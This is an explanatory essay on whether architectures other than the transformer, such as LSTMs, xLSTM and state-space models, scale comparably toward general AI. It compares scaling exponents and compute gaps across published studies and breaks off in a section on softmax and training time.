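# Is the transformer one of many architectures that could scale to general AI, and what would that mean for alignment?

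## What does it mean to say that the transformer is one of many workable designs?

The transformer is a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, and almost all leading language models use it in some form. It may have succeeded because it has properties that advanced AI needs and other designs lack. Or many designs might have done about as well with the same data and computing power, and engineers just scaled up the transformer first.

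Whether the transformer is one of many workable designs matters for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers used transformers to develop many of their tools for inspecting and controlling language models. If general AI (here, a system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work) could come from any of a dozen designs, some of those tools may have to work on networks that nobody has built yet, and a forecast or law based on one design could miss the others. But "one of many" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another.

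### Two ways to process a sentence

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture specifies which calculations the network performs and which results feed into which. The architecture stays fixed while training sets the weights. A language model is trained to guess the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). After each batch of guesses, backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

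In the sentence "The letters that the lawyer sent were lost", a model that has read as far as "sent" should predict "were" rather than "was", because the verb must agree with "letters", four words back. The nearest noun, "lawyer", is singular and would wrongly suggest "was".

A recurrent network carries one list of numbers, the hidden state, through the sentence. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from before the pandemic, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at that time its chief scientist, described the whole idea in two steps: the network maintains a hidden state, and when an observation arrives it updates that state. In symbols,

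h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t) )

where x(t) is the current word, h(t−1) is the memory so far, and f is the same learned function at every step. When "letters" arrives, the fact that it is plural has to enter the hidden state. It then has to survive four updates, for "that", "the", "lawyer" and "sent", in a memory that never grows. The LSTM, the classic recurrent network, adds gates: learned multipliers between zero and one that control how much of the old memory stays and how much new material comes in. Gates help, but backpropagation must still carry the error signal back through every step, and over a long text the signal tends to fade or explode.

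A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every word. At "sent", it computes a query, and at each position up to and including "sent", it computes a key and a value. The attention operation multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. After training, the weights at "sent" might be 0.7 on "letters", 0.1 on "lawyer" and 0.2 spread over the rest, so the average is mostly what the network has stored about "letters", including that it is plural. Attention takes the same number of steps however far apart the words are. A small network then processes each position separately, and the model repeats both operations through dozens of layers before it turns the final list at "sent" into a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

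The designs differ in the computation they need to use earlier text. Every position in a transformer draws on all the earlier ones, so a text of 2,000 words involves about two million pairs of positions, and a text of 4,000 words about eight million. A recurrent network only goes from 2,000 updates to 4,000, but it must perform them one after another. A transformer in training can process all positions at once, which suits graphics chips.

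In Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), Sutskever gave three reasons for the transformer's success: it handles long sequences naturally, it is comparatively easy to train with backpropagation, and it runs fast on graphics chips. He said nobody had got a recurrent network to make good use of more than about a hundred words, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, worked with 2,000. The second and third reasons describe how well the transformer suited the tools of its time and don't limit what other kinds of network could represent. Designers have since worked on the weaknesses of recurrent networks. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent, but their memory update is simple enough to train in parallel, and hybrids mix such layers with attention.

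### How loss falls with scale

Researchers usually compare designs by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter, the loss on that word is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At a probability of one half, it is about 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average across the words in a large body of text. It can never reach zero, because no one can fully predict what a writer will put next.

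A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the losses of many models of different sizes. In its simplest form it reads

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power spent on training and E is the unpredictability of the text itself. What remains after subtracting E is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how fast it falls and the coefficient A sets its level. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer known as Gwern published after the release of GPT-3, reproduces such curves from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues and adds that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, continued the line. Gwern had taken the results of earlier large models as a hint that the curves were already starting to bend, and that by 100 billion weights further scaling might be hard to justify.

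Invented figures show why the exponent and the coefficient need to be treated separately. Design A has a coefficient of 1 and an exponent of 0.10. Design B has the same exponent but a coefficient of 1.2. Design C has the same coefficient as A but a slightly smaller exponent, 0.08.

| Training compute (units) | Reducible loss, A | Reducible loss, B | Reducible loss, C | Extra compute B needs to match A | Extra compute C needs to match A |
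|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 6.2 times | none |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 6.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 6.2 times | 32 times |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 6.2 times | 178 times |

B is always 20 per cent worse than A and needs about six times the compute to match it (1.2 to the power of 10). This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain of A over B, stays the same as both grow. C starts level with A but falls further and further behind. C beats B in small experiments but loses to it above around 9,000 units, so a laboratory that ranked the designs from small experiments would wrongly put C ahead of B.

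With exponents this small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. If B's coefficient were 2 instead of 1.2, B would need 1,024 times as much compute as A to reach the same loss, even though their exponents are the same.

### The term from physics

Physicists put water and certain magnets in the same universality class because they behave alike near their critical temperatures, even though they have little else in common. When water is heated in a sealed vessel under enough pressure, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks until it vanishes at about 374 °C. The magnets' magnetisation also shrinks to zero at a critical temperature. Just below the critical temperature, both quantities follow a power law in the distance from that temperature, with the same exponent of about 0.33. The critical temperatures and the coefficients differ.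 Membership in a universality class depends on a few general features, such as the number of spatial dimensions, and not on chemistry. A film of the same kind of magnet one atom thick has an exponent of 1/8 and belongs to another class.

Universality in physics, then, applies only within limits, and the term should be limited in the same way when applied to architectures. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests, as a possibility to explore, that a broad set of deep architectures share the exponents that describe how loss falls as training data grows, though their coefficients could differ considerably. The set would include transformers and perhaps state-space models and convolutional networks (which process a text or image through a sliding window). It probably excludes shallow networks and kernel methods (an older technique that compares each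 new input with stored examples by a fixed measure of similarity), since neither can learn even simple artificial grammars.

In their position paper *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) go further and argue that current large language models belong to a class with fixed exponents for training time and for network width and depth. They expect those exponents to hold across a wide range of data and architectural details, and they attribute the practical differences between models to the coefficients. The two papers measure loss against different quantities, so their exponents need not agree. They do differ on how much the data matters, since the first paper treats the exponents as specific to a dataset.

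### Three claims under one slogan

The claim closest to the physics is that members of the class have the same exponent when they train on the same data. Laboratories can test this today for designs like A and B by training each at many sizes, over a wide range of compute, and fitting the curves. If one design's exponent stays lower than another's by more than the uncertainty of the fit, the two do not belong to the same class. A curve that flattens, so that more compute stops improving the results, would refute the claim even more clearly.

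Several things can spoil the test. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on text sampled from simpler and simpler language models, down to one that looks only at the preceding word, and the exponents shifted steadily as the text became less complex. Two designs trained on different texts may therefore have different exponents for reasons unrelated to design. When models come close to E, the irreducible loss, almost no reducible loss remains to show a difference between them, and a small error in the estimate of E changes the fitted exponent. Engineers have also spent years learning how to train transformers well, so a rival design can appear to have a bad exponent when its training settings were badly chosen.

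The claim that a class of designs scales like transformers needs a list of the class's members in advance. If designs that fail the test can be dropped afterward, "the class" just means all the designs that scale like transformers, and the claim is true by definition and uninformative.

Most people who say that transformers are nothing special are probably making a different claim. They mean that designs may vary in efficiency, even widely, but each would reach general AI at a price that some company or government could pay. On this affordable-cost claim, a factor of six is tolerable, since it turns a one-billion-dollar training run into a six-billion-dollar one. A factor of 178 raises the price to 178 billion dollars, and a factor of 1,024 raises it to about a trillion. The cost of use also counts, since a design that is cheap to train may be expensive to run on long texts.

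A design whose exponent differs from the transformer's could still reach general AI with a practical amount of compute, if the difference is small enough that the gap is manageable at the scale required. Sharing the transformer's exponent isn't enough, since a design can still need too much compute, like the one whose coefficient was 2. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal abilities, because loss is an average over all words. Two designs could have the same loss while one of them fails at a rare but necessary skill, such as retrieving an exact detail from a long document. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a scaling law predicts how accurately a model guesses the next word, and that linking this accuracy to reasoning is a separate problem. He believed there was a link but thought it was complicated.

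A compute gap that outgrows any realistic budget would count against the affordable-cost claim, and so would an ability that one design keeps failing to acquire at sizes where another has it. The claim also assumes that some design in the class can reach general AI. Sutskever has grown doubtful that scaling current methods will be enough. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything. If the whole class shares this shortfall, the transformer is one of many designs that stop short of general AI. Because of this assumption, nobody can fully confirm the claim before general AI exists, and the evidence until then is indirect.

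The remaining claim is that, in principle, many architectures could produce general AI given unlimited size, data, precision and time. Much of the support for it comes from mathematics. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs if the layer is wide enough. There are also proofs that transformers are computationally universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a programmable computer can. But *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) notes that earlier proofs of this kind assumed weights of infinite precision, and that it remains unknown whether recurrent networks are universal when trained and run conventionally.

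Refuting the in-principle claim for a design requires a proof that no network of that design, however large, can carry out some computation that general AI needs. Such proofs exist for restricted setups. For example, a transformer that must answer in a single pass has a fixed number of steps for a text of a given length, so some numbers are always too long for it to divide, though it can overcome this limit if it is allowed to write out its work. When everything is unlimited, the claim is hard to refute but uninformative, because it covers even kernel methods and one-layer networks, which no one proposes to scale up to general AI. It also concerns only whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them, and much of the history of recurrent networks is about that difference.

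### The early argument

The debate took its present shape after GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis* presented intelligence as the product of simple units and simple learning rules at enormous scale. It described GPT-3's architecture as already obsolete and suggested that large networks might not need complicated attention mechanisms, since fully connected networks (in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer) did surprisingly well on many tasks. The essay also quoted Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose team had seen networks learn how to learn, whichever architecture they used. He said "You can't stop it" from happening if the system has a memory, training by reward shapes that memory, and the tasks are related to one another.

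That observation gives the credit to the tasks rather than the network. AI safety researchers made the same point more explicitly in a 2020 debate about whether, within five years, many other architectures would also turn out to improve substantially as they grew. The sceptical answer was that the focus on architecture was misplaced. It distinguished a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis says that a bigger model with more data does better on an unsolved task, given some tuning and no new algorithm. This holds for almost any architecture, except in odd cases such as a one-layer network that only grows wider. The strong hypothesis says that there is a task whose solution would lead to general AI, that data for it is plentiful, and that some known architecture can solve it with a reasonable amount of time and money.

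On this analysis, the scarce ingredient is the task. Predicting text was the only known candidate, with simulated worlds full of interacting agents as a possible second. Transformers were the best architecture for predicting text, but others, including recurrent networks, would show the same pattern of improvement at a lower level of performance. This is design B in the table, which combines the shared-exponent claim with an optimistic guess about the compute required. An immediate objection was that even if architecture matters little for raw ability, it might matter for safety or for how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. The reply was that this would be surprising among equally capable systems, but neither side had much evidence and nobody could rule it out.

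By 2022, defenders of the wide-class view had a fuller argument that many of the transformer's parts are optional. The original model had an encoder and a decoder, but GPT-3 has no encoder, and BERT, a Google model, has no decoder. Several schemes for marking word order work about equally well. Any transformer is, in principle, a small part of a much larger and more densely connected network that could learn the same thing, so the transformer's design mainly saves parameters and makes training easier. The defenders also pointed to a recurrent network without attention that matched transformers of similar size, though they admitted that no one had tried the design at 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Those larger trials came later. They argued that the transformer won because it arrived early and trained well in parallel, and that money and talent then followed the proven option.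 If they are right, progress need not stall for long if the transformer reaches a dead end.

The fact that each part of the transformer has a substitute suggests that other designs could work, but it doesn't show that a network could do without all the original parts at once. GPT-3 dropped the encoder and BERT dropped the decoder, but both kept attention. The point about larger networks supports only the claim that other designs could work in principle. The recurrent network that matched the transformer is much better evidence because it shows what another design does after actual training, though its scale was a weakness.

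A bolder position in the same debate held that an architecture's inductive biases, meaning what it makes easy or hard to learn whatever the data, stop mattering at scales that are small in absolute terms and already within existing budgets. This requires only that the design let signals pass forwards through the network, and backwards during training, without exploding or dying away. On this view, successful networks resemble each other even though there are many ways for a network to fail. Deep stacks of fully connected layers, for example, had long looked hopeless but turned out to need little more than normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers.

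People who take this position also tend to think that far better architectures exist, with better exponents as well as better coefficients. The two views are compatible, because today's designs can perform similarly and all be far from the best. The two 2026 papers on universality also allow for better architectures. Liu and Gore hope that studying the current class more closely will point to better classes, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* raises the possibility of an undiscovered class that learns faster from limited data.

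The LSTM's record is harder to reconcile with the wash-out position, as some enthusiasts for scale have said. Around 2021 they argued that hardly anyone had trained an LSTM language model beyond 100 million weights, because its measured performance seemed to level off there, and that without the transformer the field would have reached a plateau. The reply was that nobody can know what would have happened. Researchers were already combining LSTMs with attention before 2017, and without the transformer they would have kept working on something. This seems right, but it supports only recurrent networks with attention added, and doesn't show that the LSTM alone was good enough.

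Sutskever had worked with both kinds of network, and he sometimes rated recurrent networks more highly than the LSTM's record would suggest. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that they "can do anything we'd want a system to do" and might make a comeback. In the 2022 interview with Clearer Thinking, he thought it very possible that "a little bit of work" would make them competitive with transformers, though he saw no need for it while transformers were doing so well. He based this on what the field had since learned about training, and said that the older recurrent networks would not have benefited from the extra words in a 2,000-word text. His remarks therefore support the idea that an improved recurrent network could compete with transformers, but not that the LSTM of 2017 would have been enough.

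The most direct objection to the wide-class view in 2022 was that if slightly better architectures were easy to find, as the view implies, someone would have found them. Large companies had presumably put some teams on scaling and others on new designs after 2017, but the celebrated results in language all came from scaling, and five years later the transformer still had no successor. Those who disagreed replied that a slightly better design is not enough, because it has to beat one that everyone understands and that already has software. They also argued that a researcher with a promising idea usually gains more by using a transformer in a new way than by replacing it. Sutskever told Patel in an interview that the transformer itself was not obvious to almost anyone beforehand, which is another reason to be cautious about assuming that companies would have found a better design.

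The objection weakens the idea that better designs are easy to find, but it does little to rule out designs that are equally good. The person who raised it agreed, and was unsurprised that a large enough recurrent network could do about as well as a transformer. Companies have no reason to switch to a design that is only as good, so one would expect the transformer to dominate products whether its rivals are equal or inferior. Training each design on the same data with the same compute can distinguish these two cases.

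## Do different architectures improve at the same rate with scale?

In several comparisons since 2017, some architectures improved at nearly the same rate with scale, while others seemed to improve more slowly. Refinements to the transformer hardly change its scaling exponent. The LSTM of the 2010s seems to have a lower exponent than the transformer, so its disadvantage grows with compute. But a redesigned LSTM improves at almost the same rate as a transformer, and in its developers' tests it reached a lower loss for the same compute.

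### Early comparisons

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) included a small test of LSTMs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the paper that made scaling laws widely known. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and measured the loss at each position. With the same number of weights, the LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. The LSTMs' average disadvantage therefore depends on the length of the passages.

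This comparison held the number of weights equal, and holding compute equal can give a different ranking. Kaplan and colleagues also tested a recurrent transformer, which applies the same weights several times. It did slightly better than an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights, but slightly worse than one using the same compute. Changing the proportions of an ordinary transformer made little difference. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This is good evidence that a transformer's exact shape doesn't matter much, but we can't infer much from it about models without attention.

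Other early studies disagreed about whether the exponent depends on the architecture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites Hestness and colleagues (2017) and a study of machine translation by Bansal and colleagues (2022), which both found little change in the exponent across architectures or training methods. It also cites Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs in models of recorded speech. These results can all be correct, since the exponent may differ between some pairs of designs and not others.

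In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google ran a much broader test. They trained over 100 models from ten families of design, most of them variants of the transformer. They report sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights, although the largest model in their main results table has 29.6 billion. Every model trained on the same web text for the same number of steps. They did not include an LSTM.

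Tay and colleagues fitted a straight line to performance against compute for each design. The plain transformer had the steepest line, with a slope of 0.54, which means that its loss fell by about 0.54 for each tenfold increase in the compute of one pass through the network. The slope was 0.49 for a variant with a different feed-forward layer, 0.32 for a convolutional network, and 0.25 for the Performer, which approximates attention using compute proportional to the length of the text. They concluded that the plain transformer scales best, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. For example, the Evolved Transformer, a design produced by automated search, had a loss of 2.45 against the transformer's 2.47 at the smallest size, but 1.55 against 1.49 at the largest.

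Small differences between these slopes mean little, partly because the slopes are not exponents. In the invented example, designs A and B share an exponent, but a thousandfold increase in compute lowers A's reducible loss by 0.50 and B's by 0.60. B is less efficient, yet its line is steeper because it starts with more reducible loss. The shared training settings also came from T5, an earlier Google transformer, and may have suited the other designs less well.

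The Performer's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. With about 60 million weights, its loss was 2.44 and the transformer's was 2.02. With about 740 million, its loss was 2.16 and the transformer's was 1.61. The gap grew from 0.42 to 0.55, so either the Performer's exponent is lower or the common settings suited it less as it grew.

In the same experiments, two models reached the same loss but differed in ability, which comparing loss alone would not have revealed. The largest MLP-Mixer, which combines the words of the input through fully connected layers instead of attention, reached a loss of 1.61, as did a transformer a quarter of its size. After both had trained further on language-understanding tasks, the transformer scored 78.3 on the SuperGLUE test and the MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE often requires a model to relate two passages within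 its input, and that designs such as convolutional networks are poorly equipped to do this.

### How a difference in exponents turns into a cost

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from a small transformer, they could account for less than a factor of ten. They therefore looked for changes whose benefit grows with compute, and the switch from LSTMs to transformers was an obvious candidate.

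They trained three designs on the same web text with the same tokens. The modern transformer ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million weights. The "retro" transformer undid four changes that had become standard since 2017: the activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each layer), the normalisation, the marking of word order, and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far training shifts the weights at each step. The LSTM ranged from 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and mostly followed a strong recipe from 2017.

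For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes in short trial runs, and used the results to set the rate for the full runs. They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 to account for the unpredictability of the text, and fitted a power law to the results.

The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

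A short calculation connects the exponents to the gaps. Suppose that the better design's reducible loss is A × C^(−a) and the worse design's is B × C^(−b), with a larger than b. If the worse design uses compute C, the better one reaches the same loss with some smaller amount, C′, where

A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b)

Solving this for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C / C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

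The power of C is zero when the exponents are equal, which is why the ratio between designs A and B stayed constant.

The LSTM's exponent, b, can be calculated from the two measured gaps. At a given reducible loss, the gap is proportional to that loss raised to the power −(1/b − 1/a). As the loss falls from 3.4 to 2.5, the gap grows from 7.9 to 29, a factor of about 3.7, so 1/b − 1/a is about 4.2. With a at 0.093, b is about 0.067. This matches the value in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, 0.067 with a fit uncertainty of 0.001.

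So 1 − b/a is about 0.28, and the gap grows by a factor of about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. It grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, because the LSTM then needs more than ten times as much compute to match the transformer.

The table below applies the fitted curves at several loss levels. It uses 0.0667 for the LSTM's exponent because rounding to 0.067 would lower the first two gaps to about 7 and 25.

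| Reducible loss | Transformer compute (operations) | LSTM compute (operations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^16 | 8 times |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 30 times |
| 2.0 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 76 times |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 260 times |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1,400 times |

Most of this table is extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and trained on 40 tokens per weight, which comes to about 10^17 operations by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. If that is right, even the 29-fold gap depends on extending the LSTM's curve about tenfold beyond the largest run. The models were also very weak. A reducible loss of 2.5 means a total loss of 4.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 80 for the correct token.

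Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate further, to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. They estimate that, at this scale, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as much compute as a retro transformer with a good balance between size and data. A training run that costs $1 million with the transformer would cost about $1.3 billion with the LSTM. For the old LSTM, these estimates contradict the shared-exponent claim and count heavily against the affordable-cost claim.

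The refinements to the transformer and its training, by contrast, look like adjustments to the coefficient. Separate tests of the four changes implied that together they would cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but the measured reduction was only a factor of 1.33. Even if the difference between the exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 is real, it would increase that factor by only about 10 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. The choice between two common optimisers, the procedures that update the weights during training, made a 1.67-fold difference, which showed little sign of growing with scale.

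### How reliable is the LSTM's exponent?

The stated uncertainty of 0.001 covers only how well a straight line fits the points on a logarithmic plot. Gundlach and colleagues say that tuning, the assumed unpredictability of the text and the choice of data are probably larger sources of error. To test how much the exponents matter, they made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations fixed. Their central estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 from all the innovations they counted is 3,360-fold, but with the altered exponents it ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The 1,300-fold figure for the LSTM is part of that total and is about as uncertain.

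Exponents from different studies are not a useful check on each other, because they also vary with the training text. DeepMind's 2022 study of transformers, by Hoffmann and colleagues, found an exponent of 0.154 using different data and tokens. That differs from 0.093, the other transformer exponent, by more than twice the difference between the transformer and the LSTM here.

Tuning is a more serious concern. The 2017 recipe for LSTMs included dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep a network from memorising a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues found that one of their LSTMs reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it, so they left it out. On the LSTM's own fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between the LSTM and the transformer at a reducible loss of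 3.4.

There may be other settings like it. The group found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that a thorough search at every size could narrow the gap or change the exponent. A constant handicap from poor tuning would affect only the LSTM's coefficient, so tuning could explain the lower exponent only if the settings got worse as the LSTM grew. That is possible, because the learning rates for the full runs came from a curve fitted to short trials to relate the best rate to size, and this method may work better for one design than another.

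The models trained on passages of 128 tokens, or about 90 words at the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues measured in their own data. Passages this short should favour the LSTM, since its known weakness is with later tokens and Sutskever thought recurrent networks could handle 90 words, but it still had the lower exponent. However, the training procedure carried the LSTM's error signal back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from connections across the whole passage. This was normal practice for LSTMs, so the experiment tested the LSTM together with its usual training method.

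The LSTM also had only one layer, so it could grow only in width, whereas the transformers became deeper as they became wider. Gundlach and colleagues had good reason to use one layer, since two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried and had a lower exponent. But the 2020 sceptics of architecture had already set aside one-layer networks that only grow wider as an odd exception. The result is therefore fair evidence about the LSTM as people used it around 2017, but weaker evidence about recurrent networks in general.

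### A newer LSTM keeps up

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tested a recurrent network at much larger scale, comparing transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs. The models had 80 million to 7 billion weights and trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 operations, nearly a million times the estimate above for Gundlach's largest LSTM. xLSTM had lower loss than the transformers at the same compute across almost the whole range, spanning nearly five orders of magnitude.

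The fitted exponents were close. At 22 training tokens per weight, about the best ratio for a transformer, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At 110 tokens per weight, they were 0.047 and 0.046. Taken literally, these exponents mean the transformer would slowly catch up, by about 15 per cent in compute for each tenfold increase in compute at 22 tokens per weight, and by about 5 per cent at 110.

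Even this small difference may come from the method. Beck and colleagues fitted these exponents to the whole loss, without subtracting the part that no model can remove, which makes every exponent look smaller. In Gundlach's experiments, an exponent of 0.093 would look like 0.053 when 2.5 of a total loss of 4.4 is reducible. The effect is stronger for the design with the lower loss, because a larger share of its loss is irreducible. xLSTM had the lower loss, so its fitted exponent would be slightly lower even if both designs had the same true exponent. The results are compatible with a shared exponent, and xLSTM's advantage lies in the coefficient.

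Part of xLSTM's advantage comes from its recurrent update, which takes less compute than attention. The models trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, and at that length attention takes up a considerable share of a transformer's compute. The same amount of compute can therefore train a larger xLSTM. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best model for each amount of compute, the transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line relating loss to model size. A well-trained xLSTM was about as good as a well-trained transformer with the same number of weights, but took less compute to train. xLSTM also came out ahead when they repeated the experiment with passages of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and its lead grew with passage length.

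Five of the study's authors work at Johannes Kepler University in Linz or at NXAI, a company there, and both groups develop xLSTM. The study is still useful, but the transformers may not have received equal care. Both designs were trained with a recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model. If tuning could have hurt the results of Gundlach's LSTM, it could have hurt the transformers' results here too. The transformers also used a plain design based on Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, without later methods for making attention more efficient.

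Beck and colleagues measured how the best size for a transformer grows with the compute budget and found an exponent of 0.575, close to the 0.571 that Porian and colleagues had found independently. The agreement makes it unlikely that their transformer baseline was badly broken, but it can't exclude a modest handicap, which might be enough to reverse a small lead. The similarity between the two architectures' exponents is harder to explain by bias than the lead is, since a constant disadvantage wouldn't change the exponents. Beck and colleagues also cite Shen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that several other designs whose compute grows in proportion to text length scaled about as well as transformers.

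The study only compares losses. It didn't test whether the two designs have the same abilities at the same loss, and the MLP-Mixer's scores give some reason to doubt that they do.

### What changed between the old LSTM and the new one

xLSTM differs from the original LSTM in almost every part. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) identifies three weaknesses of the original. The LSTM has trouble replacing stored information when a better candidate arrives, each of its memory cells holds a single number, and its training has to process text one word at a time.

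In the old LSTM, a memory cell updates as

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × z(t)

where z(t) is the new material, f(t) is the gate on the old memory and i(t) is the input gate. Pöppel and colleagues let the input gate rise above one and grow exponentially, with a running total that keeps the numbers in check. An important new item can then outweigh everything stored before it.

They also replaced the single number with a square table. In the simplest case, a memory of 1,000 numbers becomes one of a million. For each word, the network computes a key and a value, as a transformer does, and adds their product to the table. Later it multiplies the table by a query to retrieve the value. This resembles attention, but the network keeps a compressed sum of the past instead of a separate record of every word. The network's scaling exponent doesn't measure what this memory can hold.

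The third change lets training run in parallel. In the old LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the hidden state from the previous step. In the table-based version, they depend only on the current input to the layer. Pöppel and colleagues also kept a version in which the gates still depend on the previous hidden state, but the models in the scaling study use only the table-based one.

The xLSTM paper tests which changes mattered by turning an old LSTM into an xLSTM step by step and training each version on the same 15 billion tokens. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The paper reports perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and the table converts it back to loss.

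| Design | Weights (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old LSTM with many layers | 608 | 7.79 |
| With residual connections and normalisation | 506 | 3.57 |
| With feed-forward layers that expand and compress the signal | 506 | 3.26 |
| With exponential gates | 427 | 2.87 |
| With table memory in most layers | 408 | 2.60 |

A Llama-style transformer with 407 million weights reached 2.66 on the same data.

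The largest improvement came from residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, so that signals can pass through a deep network. Transformers have had them since 2017. Without them, the old LSTM with many layers barely learned, which may be why Gundlach's two-layer LSTMs did worse than those with one. This improvement supports the view that much of the apparent difference between architectures comes from how well signals pass through the network. But it left the LSTM at 3.57, far behind the transformer, and the changes to the feed-forward layers, gates and memory made up the rest.

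xLSTM thus owes its performance partly to components that it shares with transformers. The version in the scaling study alternates memory layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer alternates attention with feed-forward layers, and the main difference between the two is how they combine information from different words. The comparison is good evidence that a network can do without standard attention and still improve at about the transformer's rate. It is much weaker evidence that a network could do so after dropping the deep residual stack or parallel training as well, because xLSTM keeps both.

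A comparison at four sizes also suggests that transformers and some recurrent designs, including a state-space model, improve at similar rates. Pöppel and colleagues trained xLSTM, Mamba (the state-space model) and a Llama-style transformer on 300 billion tokens each. xLSTM's loss was 0.083 lower than the transformer's at about 160 million weights and 0.060 lower at 1.4 billion. Mamba's lead shrank from 0.052 to 0.032. Leads should shrink when designs share a scaling exponent, because the reducible loss itself is shrinking. Four sizes and one amount of data can't establish that the exponents are equal, but neither recurrent design fell steadily further behind the transformer the way Gundlach's LSTM did.

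None of these experiments shows which change raised the exponent, because the step-by-step conversion used models of roughly one size. Depth is one candidate, since the LSTM in Gundlach's experiments could only grow wider. Memory is another, since the old LSTM's memory grows in proportion to its width, while the number of weights in its recurrent layer grows with the square of the width. Training the old LSTM at a range of sizes, with only residual connections added, would help separate the two. If its exponent rose to match the transformer's, depth would be the better explanation, and the old gates and small memory would affect only the coefficient.

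## Why might many networks share the same scaling exponents?

Transformers and xLSTM combine words in different ways, yet as compute grows, their losses fall at almost the same rate. Both may contain the same bottlenecks, which slow learning in the same way regardless of the rest of the design. Or the training text may determine the rate for any network good enough to learn from it.

Liu and Gore developed the bottleneck explanation in June 2026. They write the loss as three shrinking terms and a constant:

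L = a / τ^(1/3) + b / m + c / ℓ + E

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. The width m is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, ℓ is the number of layers, and E is still the unpredictability of the text. They expect the exponents 1/3, 1 and 1 to stay fixed, and each term comes from a separate mechanism.

### Training time and the softmax

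The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Attention uses the same function to turn its scores into weights. With two candidates, a score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. A network therefore needs large gaps between scores to produce a probability close to 1, and each further increase in the gap raises the probability by less.

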